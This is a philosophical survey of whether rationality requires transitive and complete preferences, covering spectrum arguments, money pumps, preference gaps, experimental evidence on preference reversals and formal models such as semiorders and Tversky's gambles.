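If the fruit-eater's three preferences clash, some requirement of rationality presumably forbids holding all three, and transitivity is the natural candidate. In its wide-scope form, transitivity is the requirement that, if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you prefer A to C. A second requirement, asymmetry, is that if you prefer C to A, you do not prefer A to C.

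A cycle brings these two requirements into conflict, just as the wedding guest's beliefs did. Let p be that the fruit-eater prefers strawberries to apples and apples to cherries, r that she prefers cherries to strawberries, and q that she prefers strawberries to cherries. Then:

1. Rationality requires of her that p → q.
2. Rationality requires of her that r → not q.

Like the guest, she must change her mind to satisfy both requirements, in her case by dropping one of her three original preferences. Longer cycles work the same way. If someone prefers each of ten fruits to the next, applying transitivity repeatedly ranks the first above the tenth, which conflicts with a preference for the tenth over the first.

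All this assumes that rationality requires preferences to be transitive. One common defence is that a trader can exploit anyone whose preferences cycle. Another starts from the meaning of "better than" and does not depend on cyclic preferences being harmful.

### The logic of "better than"

Broome holds that all comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic. If Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, then Ann is taller than Cy. "Better than" is the comparative of "good", so it is transitive too. If someone prefers whatever she believes to be better, and her beliefs about what is better are consistent, her preferences will not form a cycle.

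*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) discusses a reply from Larry Temkin, the best-known critic of transitivity. Temkin grants that "better than" is transitive by definition in one sense, but he thinks that in another important sense, one outcome is better than another if you would have most reason to prefer it. In this sense, an outcome may have no single degree of goodness that settles how it compares with everything else. If so, a person could have most reason to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. We need examples to tell whether this ever happens.

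### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn published one such example in 1990. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's version (*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, 2005), Alice wears a device that passes a continuous electric current through her body. Its dial has settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. After experimenting freely with the settings for a time, she may turn the dial up by one each week and receive $10,000 each time, but she can never turn it back. Quinn supposes that she cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so she always seems to have a good reason to go up one more. At 1,000, however, she is in such pain that she would give back all $10 million to return to 0. She therefore prefers each setting to the one below it, but prefers 0 to 1,000.

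Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that neighbouring settings cannot all feel the same. If Alice feels no pain at 0 and each setting feels exactly like the one before, she feels no pain at 1,000. Because her sensations may vary from moment to moment, they describe each setting by the probability of each level of discomfort. She might have an 82 per cent chance of feeling nothing and an 18 per cent chance of slight discomfort at setting 10, and chances of 81 and 19 per cent at setting 11. These probabilities must change somewhere on the way up, even if her senses are crude, just as a meter that registers only whole kilovolts must switch from 0 to 1 at some point as the voltage rises. Alice's pain can change as the dial goes from 0 to 1,000 even if she cannot tell setting 750 from 751 when she switches back and forth between them, because what she feels can depend on what she felt just before.

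Erik Carlson revised the example so that some steps do increase the pain, but so slightly that $10,000 seems well worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that Alice is then using a common shortcut. When two options are nearly alike in one respect and clearly different in another, people often ignore the first respect. Suppose an employer scores three applicants from 1 to 6:

| | Intelligence | Experience |
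|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 2 | 6 |
| Yusuf | 3 | 4 |
| Zoe | 4 | 2 |

The employer ignores differences of one point, and goes by intelligence if the applicants clearly differ in both intelligence and experience. Xavier beats Yusuf on experience, and Yusuf beats Zoe on experience, but Zoe beats Xavier on intelligence. Similarly, Alice ignores the pain in a thousand small comparisons and then finds it decisive when she compares 0 with 1,000.

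The shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm, but Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that a rational person would revise her preferences once she saw its effect in this case. For each other setting, Alice could instead ask what sum of money, received or paid at setting 0, would be exactly as good or bad for her as moving there. If moving to setting 11 is worth $60,000 to her, and she would pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, then 11 ranks above 749, and a ranking made this way has to be transitive.

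That guarantee is not an argument for transitivity, because someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational has no reason to adopt a method that rules them out. The diagnosis is more convincing. Alice cares about pain, but the shortcut makes her ignore it in every decision that increases it. However, the diagnosis does not apply to someone who weighs each small increase in pain and still thinks the money is worth it.

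### The spectrum arguments

Temkin and Stuart Rachels constructed cases of this second kind, in which nobody overlooks anything. Nebel's version is a series of 26 painful experiences:

- A: one year of excruciating agony.
- B: two years of pain slightly less intense than in A.
- C: four years of pain slightly less intense than in B.

The series continues in this way, with the duration doubling at each step, to Z, which is 2²⁵ years (more than 33 million) of mild pain. The lives with these experiences are equally long and otherwise neither good nor bad. B seems worse than A because pain that lasts twice as long seems worse than pain that is a little more intense, and each later experience seems worse than the previous one for the same reason. By transitivity, Z is worse than A. Yet many people think that A is worse. In a passage quoted in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Temkin says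 that the discomfort of a lifelong hangnail would be preferable to two years of torture, however long one lived.

These judgments conflict because quantity seems decisive when two pains are similar, while quality seems decisive when they are very different. Kraut, in a review of Temkin's *Rethinking the Good*, notes that many people think quality sometimes trumps quantity in this way. Temkin takes the conflict as a reason to doubt transitivity, while others doubt the judgments instead. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) agrees with Temkin that the judgments are incompatible with transitivity, but finds that his examples, apart from one involving infinity, give little reason to doubt it.

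Nebel shows that giving up transitivity does not solve the problem. He adds three years of ecstasy to every life in the series and supposes that this is just enough to make A neither good nor bad. (Anyone who disagrees can choose a different number of years.) Each life still seems worse than the one before it, and A still seems worse than Z. Life D contains eight years of severe pain.

1. D is bad overall.
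2. Anything worse than something bad is itself bad.
3. E is worse than D, so E is bad. F is worse than E, so F is bad, and so on to Z.
4. A is worse than Z, so A is bad.

This contradicts the assumption that A is neither good nor bad, and no step relies on transitivity. Someone who accepts all the comparisons must therefore reject the second step or deny that any of these lives is good or bad.

Temkin's remarks about hair suggest a way to reject it. Suppose that someone repeatedly adds many hairs to a head but each time leaves the hair slightly less evenly distributed. Each change seems to make the head hairier, but it might end up with a bald spot six inches across. Temkin concludes that a head can be hairier than a hairy head without being hairy. Nebel replies that if the amount of hair helps determine which head is hairier, it should also help determine whether a head is hairy. He adds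 that nobody could want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and not want the second.

So at least one of the comparisons is probably wrong, but it is hard to say which. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, think that some neighbours in the series are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Nebel objects that badness would still pass from one life to the next. If D is bad, and E can be compared with it but is no better, then E must be bad too, since a life that was not bad would be better than a bad one. He tentatively suggests that the argument depends on vagueness. One extra dollar never seems to make a person rich, yet billionaires are rich. Similarly, a slight reduction in intensity never seems to make up for twice the duration, but perhaps somewhere in the series it does. Accepting a false comparison that nobody can locate is uncomfortable, but "rich" and many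 other words raise the same difficulty, and the alternative is to deny that years of torture are bad.

Even if "better than" is transitive, this only helps explain why preferences should be transitive when they follow beliefs about what is better. The fruit-eater may not think any fruit is better than another. To show that her preferences are irrational, we need a requirement on preferences themselves, and it is surprisingly hard to state one that rules anything out.

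### What counts as the same option

Amartya Sen imagines a guest who may take one of two fruits, leaving the other for his host. He takes a large apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. Offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices form a cycle, but he is not irrational, because taking the large apple and leaving an orange is a different option from taking it and leaving only a small apple.

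Broome asks in *Weighing Goods* (1991) how far this kind of defence can go. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but not when he could go to Rome. If we count these as two ways of staying at home, his preferences are:

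home (refusing Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (refusing the mountains)

The cycle is gone, but the same method removes every cycle, because we can always include the rejected alternative in an option's description. "Home, refusing Rome" is available only when the alternative is Rome. If we describe every option this way, each appears in just one choice between two options, so no two preferences that Maurice could act on share an option. Broome calls such preferences practical, and concludes that transitivity does not constrain them unless something limits how finely we may describe the options.

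He offers two possible limits. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any description but requires indifference between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. Suppose that cowardice is no good reason for Maurice to distinguish the two ways of staying at home. Under the first limit, they are the same option, and his cycle returns. Under the second, he must be indifferent between them, but by transitivity the ranking above implies that he prefers the first way of staying at home.

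Both limits conflict with a view associated with David Hume. As Broome explains in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), a Humean thinks that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate one adds that some patterns of preference are irrational. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable, because moderate Humeans can keep transitivity from being empty only by saying that it is irrational for anyone to care about certain differences, which means giving up the Humean view.

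Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that decision theory starts from a description of the choice that already includes everything the person cares about. A textbook problem about bets on coloured balls, for example, lists only the winnings because it assumes the person does not also enjoy the colours. Maurice's preferences are irrational if he cares only about where he goes, which gives three options, but not if he also cares about cowardice, which gives four. He cannot claim that both descriptions are complete, so transitivity does constrain him once the description is fixed. Mamou leaves fixing it to a separate theory of representation, on which moderate Humeanism takes no position.

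Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed within that theory. But the reply suggests a limit that Humeans could accept, namely that a difference counts if the person cares about it, whether or not it is rational to care. James Dreier defends something similar. In his view, Maurice's preferences are irrational if he had not noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but did not care how his choice related to the alternative. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home while refusing Rome to mountaineering. Mamou objects that a woman with the same cycle might fail this test because she instead minds going to Rome when she could have stayed at home. This objection is a reason to test her attitude to Rome as well, but it does little to undermine Dreier's main idea.

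If options count as different only when the person choosing cares about the difference, transitivity rules out many cycles, because most people do not care about every difference between their options. But it rules out nothing for someone who cares, in every choice, about which alternative they refused. Broome would see this as a failure, since such a person could have any practical preferences at all. A moderate Humean can reasonably answer that this person's desires are very strange but not inconsistent.

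### Whether reasoning can remove a cycle

Suppose the fruit-eater has no such excuse. She cares only about which fruit she eats, and she notices that her preferences form a cycle. In *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), Broome asks whether people can come to satisfy requirements such as transitivity by reasoning.

She might reason that she prefers strawberries to apples and apples to cherries, that rationality requires transitivity, and that she therefore ought to prefer strawberries to cherries. This does not follow, because the requirement does not detach. Even if it did, she would have acquired only a belief about what she ought to prefer. That belief might lead her to intend to have the preference, but people cannot normally acquire a preference just by intending to, any more than they can come to believe it is raining because someone offers to pay them for believing it.

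To reason with her preferences, the fruit-eater would think about the fruit, without any beliefs about her own mind, much as the conference-goer decided to register by thinking about the conference. She would need words that express a preference without reporting it. Broome, who credits the idea to Jonathan Dancy, suggests "rather". On the model in Dietrich and Staras's (2022) *Reasoning in attitudes*, she would reach a new preference by saying to herself, "Rather strawberries than apples; rather apples than cherries; so, rather strawberries than cherries."

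Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turn this account into a formal model. They represent a person's state of mind as a set of attitudes. A reasoning rule consists of some premise attitudes and one conclusion attitude, and applying it adds the conclusion to any set that contains the premises. Rules never remove an attitude, and they never start from the absence of one, because Broome thinks that people cannot reason to or from an absence. A set of rules achieves a requirement if a person who applies them as far as they go ends up satisfying it, whatever attitudes she started with. The answer to Broome's question depends on the type of requirement:

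| Type | What it demands | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closedness | Having a certain attitude if you have certain others | Transitivity | Yes |
| Consistency | Not having all of certain attitudes together | No preference cycles | No |
| Completeness | Having at least one of certain attitudes | Preferring one of two options or being indifferent | Usually only with rules that can create inconsistency |

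Closedness requirements have the same form as rules, so a person can satisfy them all by having a rule for each one, with the same premises and the same conclusion. These rules will not make consistent attitudes inconsistent. If a person's attitudes are consistent, some fully rational state of mind contains them all. Because that state is fully rational, it also contains every conclusion she reaches from them by these rules, so her original attitudes and these conclusions are consistent together.

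Reasoning cannot bring someone to satisfy a consistency requirement she violates, because it only adds attitudes, and she will still have the ones that together violate the requirement. In the fruit-eater's cycle, the transitivity rule gives her a preference for strawberries over cherries but leaves her preference for cherries over strawberries in place. Applying the rule to the other pairs adds preferences for apples over strawberries and cherries over apples. She then prefers every fruit to every other, and if she keeps going she will prefer each fruit to itself. At that point she satisfies transitivity, but her preferences are more inconsistent than when she began.

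Completeness fails for a different reason. Someone with no view about strawberries and apples could adopt the rule of always preferring strawberries. But if she already prefers apples to cherries and cherries to strawberries, the rule creates a cycle. A rule of always preferring apples, or of always being indifferent, would likewise violate transitivity for people with other preferences.

People do get rid of inconsistent attitudes. Broome thinks that automatic processes normally do this, and Dietrich and colleagues describe three ways in which reasoning could help. It could remove the grounds for an attitude, so that the attitude disappears. It could produce a conflicting attitude that keeps an old one from being renewed. Finally, an attitude formed by deliberate reasoning could displace an unreflective one. The fruit-eater's new preference for strawberries over cherries might displace her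 old preference for cherries in this third way. But she could equally have started with a different pair and displaced a different preference, so the reasoning does not show which preference she should give up. Alice is better placed, because she has grounds to distrust the comparisons in which she ignored the pain.

The negative result about consistency also depends on Broome's narrow idea of reasoning. In *Abstract rationality*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2023) discuss Drucker's broader idea, on which someone who reasons to the conclusion that it is not raining has also reasoned her way out of believing that it is. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden count only the new belief as a product of reasoning and treat the loss of the old one as automatic. On Drucker's view, the fruit-eater could reason her way out of a cycle. He and they may agree about what happens in her mind and disagree only about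 how much of it to call reasoning.

The result about completeness bears on how economists explain inconsistent choices. Behavioural economists often attribute them to errors in reasoning, which assumes that people who reasoned correctly would have complete and transitive preferences. But suppose someone regularly chooses x over y in one setting and y over x in another, though nothing that matters to her has changed. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that she may have no preference between x and y, and that automatic processes settle each choice. If so, she need not have made an error, because her beliefs and preferences gave her no way to reason to a ranking.

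## What inconsistent preferences can cost

A preference cycle can be expensive, whether or not it comes from an error in reasoning. Suppose the fruit-eater, who prefers strawberries to apples, apples to cherries, and cherries to strawberries, will pay $1 to swap any fruit for one she prefers. She has some strawberries, and a trader makes her three offers.

| Offer | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
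|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strawberries and $1 | Cherries | $1 |
| 2 | Cherries and $1 | Apples | $2 |
| 3 | Apples and $1 | Strawberries | $3 |

She now has her strawberries back and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) traces the idea to a 1955 article by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In his retelling of their example, a dean charges a new professor $20 each time the professor exchanges one job offer for another.

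The trader's profit depends on four assumptions about the fruit-eater:

- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- She is willing to pay for each swap. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so there is some payment small enough for them to accept. The payment need not be in money, as long as they care about losing it.
- She has no foresight, and judges each offer as if no others would follow.
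- She has no memory, in the sense that what she gave up earlier makes no difference to her choices.

### Looking ahead

Even a rational person can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do. A good money-pump argument therefore has to assume that the fruit-eater knows every offer in advance. She can then use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer, using that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the start.

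If she reached the third offer, she would accept it and end up with strawberries, $3 poorer. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between strawberries for $3 in total and cherries for $1. She prefers cherries, so she would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between keeping her strawberries for free and getting cherries for $1, and she accepts. She pays $1 for a fruit she prefers to the one she had, which is an ordinary purchase.

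Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way round this defence in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). His trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. Backward induction then leads the agent to accept all three. But to decide on the first offer, she must predict what she would do after refusing it. If backward induction is correct, refusing is irrational, and it is unclear why she should expect to choose rationally after doing something irrational.

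The money pump in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem, and Gustafsson's book uses the same design. The trader begins by asking for $1 just to stop making offers.

```
Offer 1: pay $1 and keep the strawberries
├── accept → strawberries, $1 poorer
└── refuse → Offer 2: swap the strawberries for apples
             ├── accept → apples
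             └── refuse → Offer 3: swap the strawberries for cherries
                          ├── accept → cherries
                          └── refuse → strawberries
```

At offer 3 she would take the cherries, because she prefers them to strawberries. So at offer 2 she would be choosing between apples and cherries, and she would take the apples. This means that at offer 1 she is choosing between apples and strawberries that cost $1. She prefers the strawberries, so she pays $1 for what she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

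Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so she never has to predict what she would do after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing to pay and refusing the apples were both rational. When the trader offered the apples, she would still trust herself to choose rationally, and would foresee taking the cherries if she refused them. But she prefers apples to cherries, so refusing the apples would not be rational. So if refusing to pay is rational, she would then take the apples. But she would rather pay $1 and keep her strawberries than have apples, so refusing to pay is not rational either.

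Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the scheme to take more than a million dollars. The trader first asks for $1,000,000.02, then offers apples for one cent less, then cherries for one cent less than that, and so on down to cherries for one cent. This works if she would always pay one cent more for the preferred fruit, however high the prices. It would also take about a hundred million possible offers, and she would have to foresee all of them.

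Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given her preferences, since she would otherwise end up with apples. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they prevent her from keeping the strawberries for free even though she knows she could do so by refusing every offer.

### Holding to a plan

She could instead decide at the outset to refuse all three offers, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. She keeps her strawberries and her dollar, but at offer 3 she has to refuse cherries, which she strictly prefers to strawberries, even though no later offer could justify the refusal.

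Some defenders of resolute choice reply that the plan leaves her better off than she would have been without one. Gustafsson thinks this is a good reason to adopt the plan but not to follow it at offer 3. By then she can abandon the plan and get cherries, which she prefers. If her preferences take account of everything she cares about, he argues, it is irrational to choose against them.

She might avoid the conflict by changing her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she no longer wants the cherries. But then she has given up the cycle, and the money-pump argument is meant to show that a rational person would do that. She might also bind herself to the plan, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast to sail past the Sirens. Gustafsson replies that the trader's scheme does not include this option. If it were available but cost too much, she would not choose it, and the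 original scheme would still work.

She may instead care about keeping to her plans, or about not being the sort of person who pays for her own strawberries. Her options then differ from those in the tree, much as Maurice's two ways of staying at home differed because one was cowardly. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because at offer 3 the plan is only a fact about the past. This will not convince anyone who agrees with Hume that no preference is irrational in itself.

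*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the simpler objection that an agent who recognises a money pump can refuse to trade, even if this means choosing an option she prefers less at one step, because no rule obliges her to consider each step by itself. Gustafsson does assume something close to such a rule, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this rule, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on what she has already passed up.

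The post is right that an agent with cyclic preferences and a memory need not lose money. But she avoids the loss by ignoring one of her preferences, so the defence does little to show that those preferences are rational. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denies that rationality requires people to be resolute, because he thinks rationality applies to actions one at a time.

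### Preference gaps

Nora has a place to study law with a scholarship (A), and could exchange it for a place to study music (B). She has a preference gap between them, meaning that she prefers neither but is not indifferent. If she were indifferent, taking $100 off the law scholarship would make her prefer music, and it does not. She prefers A to the law place with $100 less (A−), but also has a preference gap between A− and B.

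Nora may therefore trade A for B, and then B for A−. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but she ends up $100 poorer than if she had kept A. Gustafsson, who credits this pump to Ruth Chang, notes that Nora's preferences don't force her to take the loss. The fruit-eater's preferences require her to pay, whereas Nora's also allow her to keep B, and then the trader makes no profit.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a policy that would prevent the loss. Under this policy, an agent never chooses an option after turning down one it strictly prefers. Once Nora has given up A, the policy rules out A−, so she keeps B. She does not prefer A− to B, so keeping B leaves her no worse off by her own standards.

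Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she looks ahead. Suppose it did. Then she would have turned down an option X and would now prefer Y to Z, but would have to take Z because Y is worse than X. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then by transitivity she prefers X to Z. Everything she could get by turning down X was therefore worse than X, so if she had looked ahead, she would not have turned it down.

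The fruit-eater cannot use this argument, because her preferences are not transitive. If she refused to pay and refused the apples, the policy would forbid her to take the cherries, because she prefers apples to cherries. She would keep her money, but only by acting against her preference for cherries over strawberries.

Gustafsson had already criticised a similar idea, that a person should keep to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. His criticism also applies to Thornley's policy. When the trader offers Nora A− in exchange for B, she can no longer have A. Gustafsson regards that loss as a sunk cost, so he sees nothing irrational in taking A−. If she takes it, her mistake was to give up A. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person actually does later, and concludes that giving up A was irrational even if she goes on to keep B. On this view, Nora should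 avoid a choice if it might leave her with something worse than the alternative and cannot leave her with anything she prefers to the alternative.

Such caution saves her from the simple pump, but *Money-Pump Arguments* describes another that exploits it. The trader makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay $100 to keep the law place.
2. Pay $200 to keep the law place.
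3. Swap the law place for the music place.
4. Swap the law place for the music place with $100 less.

At offer 4, Nora has no preference, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the worse music place and could not get her anything she prefers to the full one, so if she is cautious, she would accept offer 3. At offer 2, she would have no preference between paying $200 for law and having the full music place, so she might pay. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her $200 instead of $100 and could not get her anything she prefers to law at $100. So she pays the $100, although she could have kept the law place for free.

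Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. Under it, she would not accept the worse music place at offer 4 after refusing the full one at offer 3, and she would not pay $200 after refusing to pay $100. Refusing offer 1 can then lead only to the law place for free or the full music place. She prefers the first to paying $100 for the law place and does not disprefer the second, so refusing is now the cautious choice.

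Gustafsson's criticism shows at most that rationality does not require Nora to follow the policy, not that following it is irrational. If she can rely on herself to follow it, her preference gap need not leave her worse off. It is also hard to believe that she would be irrational to exchange law for music when she is certain she will keep the music place.

The policy needs an exception for surprises. Suppose Nora gives up the law place and the music school unexpectedly closes, leaving her to choose between law with $100 less and law with $200 less. The policy forbids both, but she should obviously take the first. Thornley can say that Nora's loss comes from not knowing the school would close, not from her preferences.

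Gustafsson's case for expected utility theory depends heavily on this dispute. His arguments for the axioms of transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete, though his argument against cycles does not. The dispute also bears on the claim that capable AI systems will become coherent to avoid such losses.

### From a possible loss to irrationality

A trader could exploit the fruit-eater, but this does not mean that any trader will, or that she is irrational. To exploit her, someone would have to know about her cycle, control the order of the offers, and make a profit before she changed her mind. Gustafsson does not claim that this is likely, or that cyclic preferences usually harm people.

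His conclusion that she is irrational depends on a further principle, that if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation. The principle is plausible because being rational should not depend on luck, as it would if the fruit-eater were rational only until she met the wrong trader. But it also means that how often cyclic preferences lead to losses doesn't settle whether they are irrational.

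The argument also depends on which losses count as signs of irrationality. Imagine a trader who offers someone $1, then $2, then $3, and so on forever, but who takes everything back and charges a fee if she never stops. Whenever she stops, she could have had more by continuing. Even someone with coherent preferences must therefore pass up a sure gain. Gustafsson concludes that passing up a gain is not in itself a sign of irrationality, but that paying for something one could have kept for free is. He argues that coherent agents who look ahead never have to make such a payment, even in an endless series of offers. This distinction saves his argument, which therefore relies heavily on it, even though forgoing a dollar leaves someone as much worse off as paying one.

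### What people have actually lost

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for evidence that people lose money in these ways. They found 107 articles that linked transitivity to money pumps or to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. None of the articles described a person who had been continually exploited through intransitive choices.

They also looked at preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how researchers ask. In a well-known experiment from 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used these two bets:

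- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

On average, each is worth about $3.85. Many people chose to play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

Arkes and colleagues explain how a trader could profit from someone's inconsistent preferences. Suppose she prefers the safer of two lottery tickets but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. The trader sells her the riskier ticket for $5, swaps it for the safer one, which she prefers, and buys that back for $3. She ends up with no ticket and $2 less than she started with.

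Of the 1,036 articles that their search on reversals produced, only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences paid for it. In all four, the experimenters traded against the participants' reversals, and the reversals or their cost fell:

- Cherry and colleagues (2003) began with a reversal rate of 33 per cent. It halved after three rounds of trading and was below 5 per cent after nine.
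- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 55 reversals before trading in one group and a single reversal after three trades.
- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that after three rounds only 2 of their 54 participants still reversed their preferences.
- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that trading did not make reversals any rarer, but it cut their average cost by 39 per cent.

These experiments are good evidence that people learn quickly when someone exploits them openly and repeatedly. They are weaker evidence about decisions such as buying a house, which people make only a few times and without anyone showing them what an inconsistency has cost. Few researchers measured the cost of reversals, so the lack of documented money pumps is also less reassuring than it sounds.

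Results are more mixed when nobody trades against the participants. Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals became much less common over five rounds of an auction. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds, even though they used real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made people more likely to show the opposite one, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one.

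Gustafsson doesn't think it is a problem for the argument that people do not let others pump them continually. If they avoid it by revising their preferences, he says, they have learned the argument's lesson. Participants in the trading experiments may have done this, but they could also have learned to state different prices without changing their preferences.

Inconsistent beliefs may lead to no greater losses than inconsistent preferences. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied men's beliefs about the PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. But the men's decisions about taking the test were not explained by their beliefs about its pros and cons, so the study provides little evidence about people who do act on their beliefs.

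Consistent beliefs can be disastrous. Arkes and colleagues point out that someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does, is coherent. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view and delayed treatment with antiretroviral drugs, which by one estimate led to some 330,000 deaths.

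## Formal models of cyclic and incomplete preferences

No single utility function can represent preferences that cycle or leave gaps, but decision theorists can still describe them exactly. They have done so by counting the criteria that favour each option, ignoring small differences, assigning utilities to pairs of options, and using several utility functions at once. These models differ in the choices they predict and recommend.

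### Several criteria and a majority vote

Suppose the fruit-eater judges fruit by taste, price and nutrition:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Strawberries | Apples | Cherries |
| Price | Apples | Cherries | Strawberries |
| Nutrition | Cherries | Strawberries | Apples |

If she prefers whichever fruit wins on more criteria, her preferences cycle. Strawberries beat apples on taste and nutrition, apples beat cherries on taste and price, and cherries beat strawberries on price and nutrition. Her rule is:

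A ≻ B if and only if more criteria rank A above B than rank B above A.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785 for voters rather than criteria. In *Nontransitive Preferences*, Fishburn suggests that the study of cyclic preferences may have started with his work.

Kenneth May looked for the pattern in individuals in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time (recounted in Fishburn 1988, *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*). The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students made cyclic choices, and all of them chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Each time, they chose the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. Random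 answers would have produced about eight cycles in each direction, so chance is a poor explanation. But the other 45 students had transitive preferences, so most students were not simply counting criteria.

The rule is weak because it ignores the size of each advantage. If cherries cost a penny less than strawberries, the penny counts as much as a large difference in taste. *Preference Based on Reasons* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2012) instead gives each reason its own numerical scale and adds an overall scale that takes all of them into account. Preferences that follow the overall scale are transitive, so caring about several things does not by itself lead to cycles.

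The intransitivity comes from using only the order of the options on each criterion. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting also applies to criteria, and it shows that any reasonable rule that compares two options only by how each criterion ranks those two will give intransitive results for some sets of rankings, unless a single criterion always decides the result.

### Differences too small to count

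The psychologist Duncan Luce pointed out in 1956 that a person who likes coffee without sugar cannot taste the difference between one cup and another with a single extra grain. She is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she prefers the unsweetened cup to one with thousands of grains. Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. In the simplest version, the agent notices a difference in utility only if it exceeds a threshold ε:

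A ≻ B if and only if u(A) > u(B) + ε.

If each grain lowers the cup's utility by 1 and ε is 50, she is indifferent between 0 and 40 grains, and between 40 and 80, but prefers 0 to 80. Her indifference is intransitive, though her strict preferences never form a cycle.

A threshold cannot account for every failure to rank two options. In one of Fishburn's examples, a member of a planning board thinks that $200,000 is the right budget for a playground. She prefers $191,000 to $190,000, and $205,000 to $206,000. But she has no preference between $191,000 and $206,000, or between $205,000 and $190,000. If the first two preferences both exceed the threshold, then

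u(191,000) + u(205,000) > u(190,000) + u(206,000) + 2ε,

so she must either prefer $191,000 to $206,000 or prefer $205,000 to $190,000. She does neither. Her difficulty is not that the sums look alike, but that she cannot compare spending too little with spending too much.

Thresholds can produce cycles when there are two criteria. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a rule called a lexicographic semiorder:

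1. If two options differ by more than ε on the first criterion, choose the one that is better on it.
2. Otherwise, choose the one that is better on the second criterion.

The employer who ranked Xavier above Yusuf, Yusuf above Zoe, and Zoe above Xavier was following this rule, with intelligence first and experience second.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to reveal the rule in people's choices. Each pays a prize with some probability and nothing otherwise.

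| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability would be hard to judge. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and so to prefer a to b, b to c, and so on, but to choose e over a because its chance of winning is clearly higher.

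Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices tended to follow this pattern. These eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. He mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember, and the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time.

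Six of the eight students had intransitive preferences by this standard, all in the predicted direction. One chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. A statistical test rejected transitivity for five students and the lexicographic semiorder for one. One student, when asked whether choosing this way could lead to intransitive preferences, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

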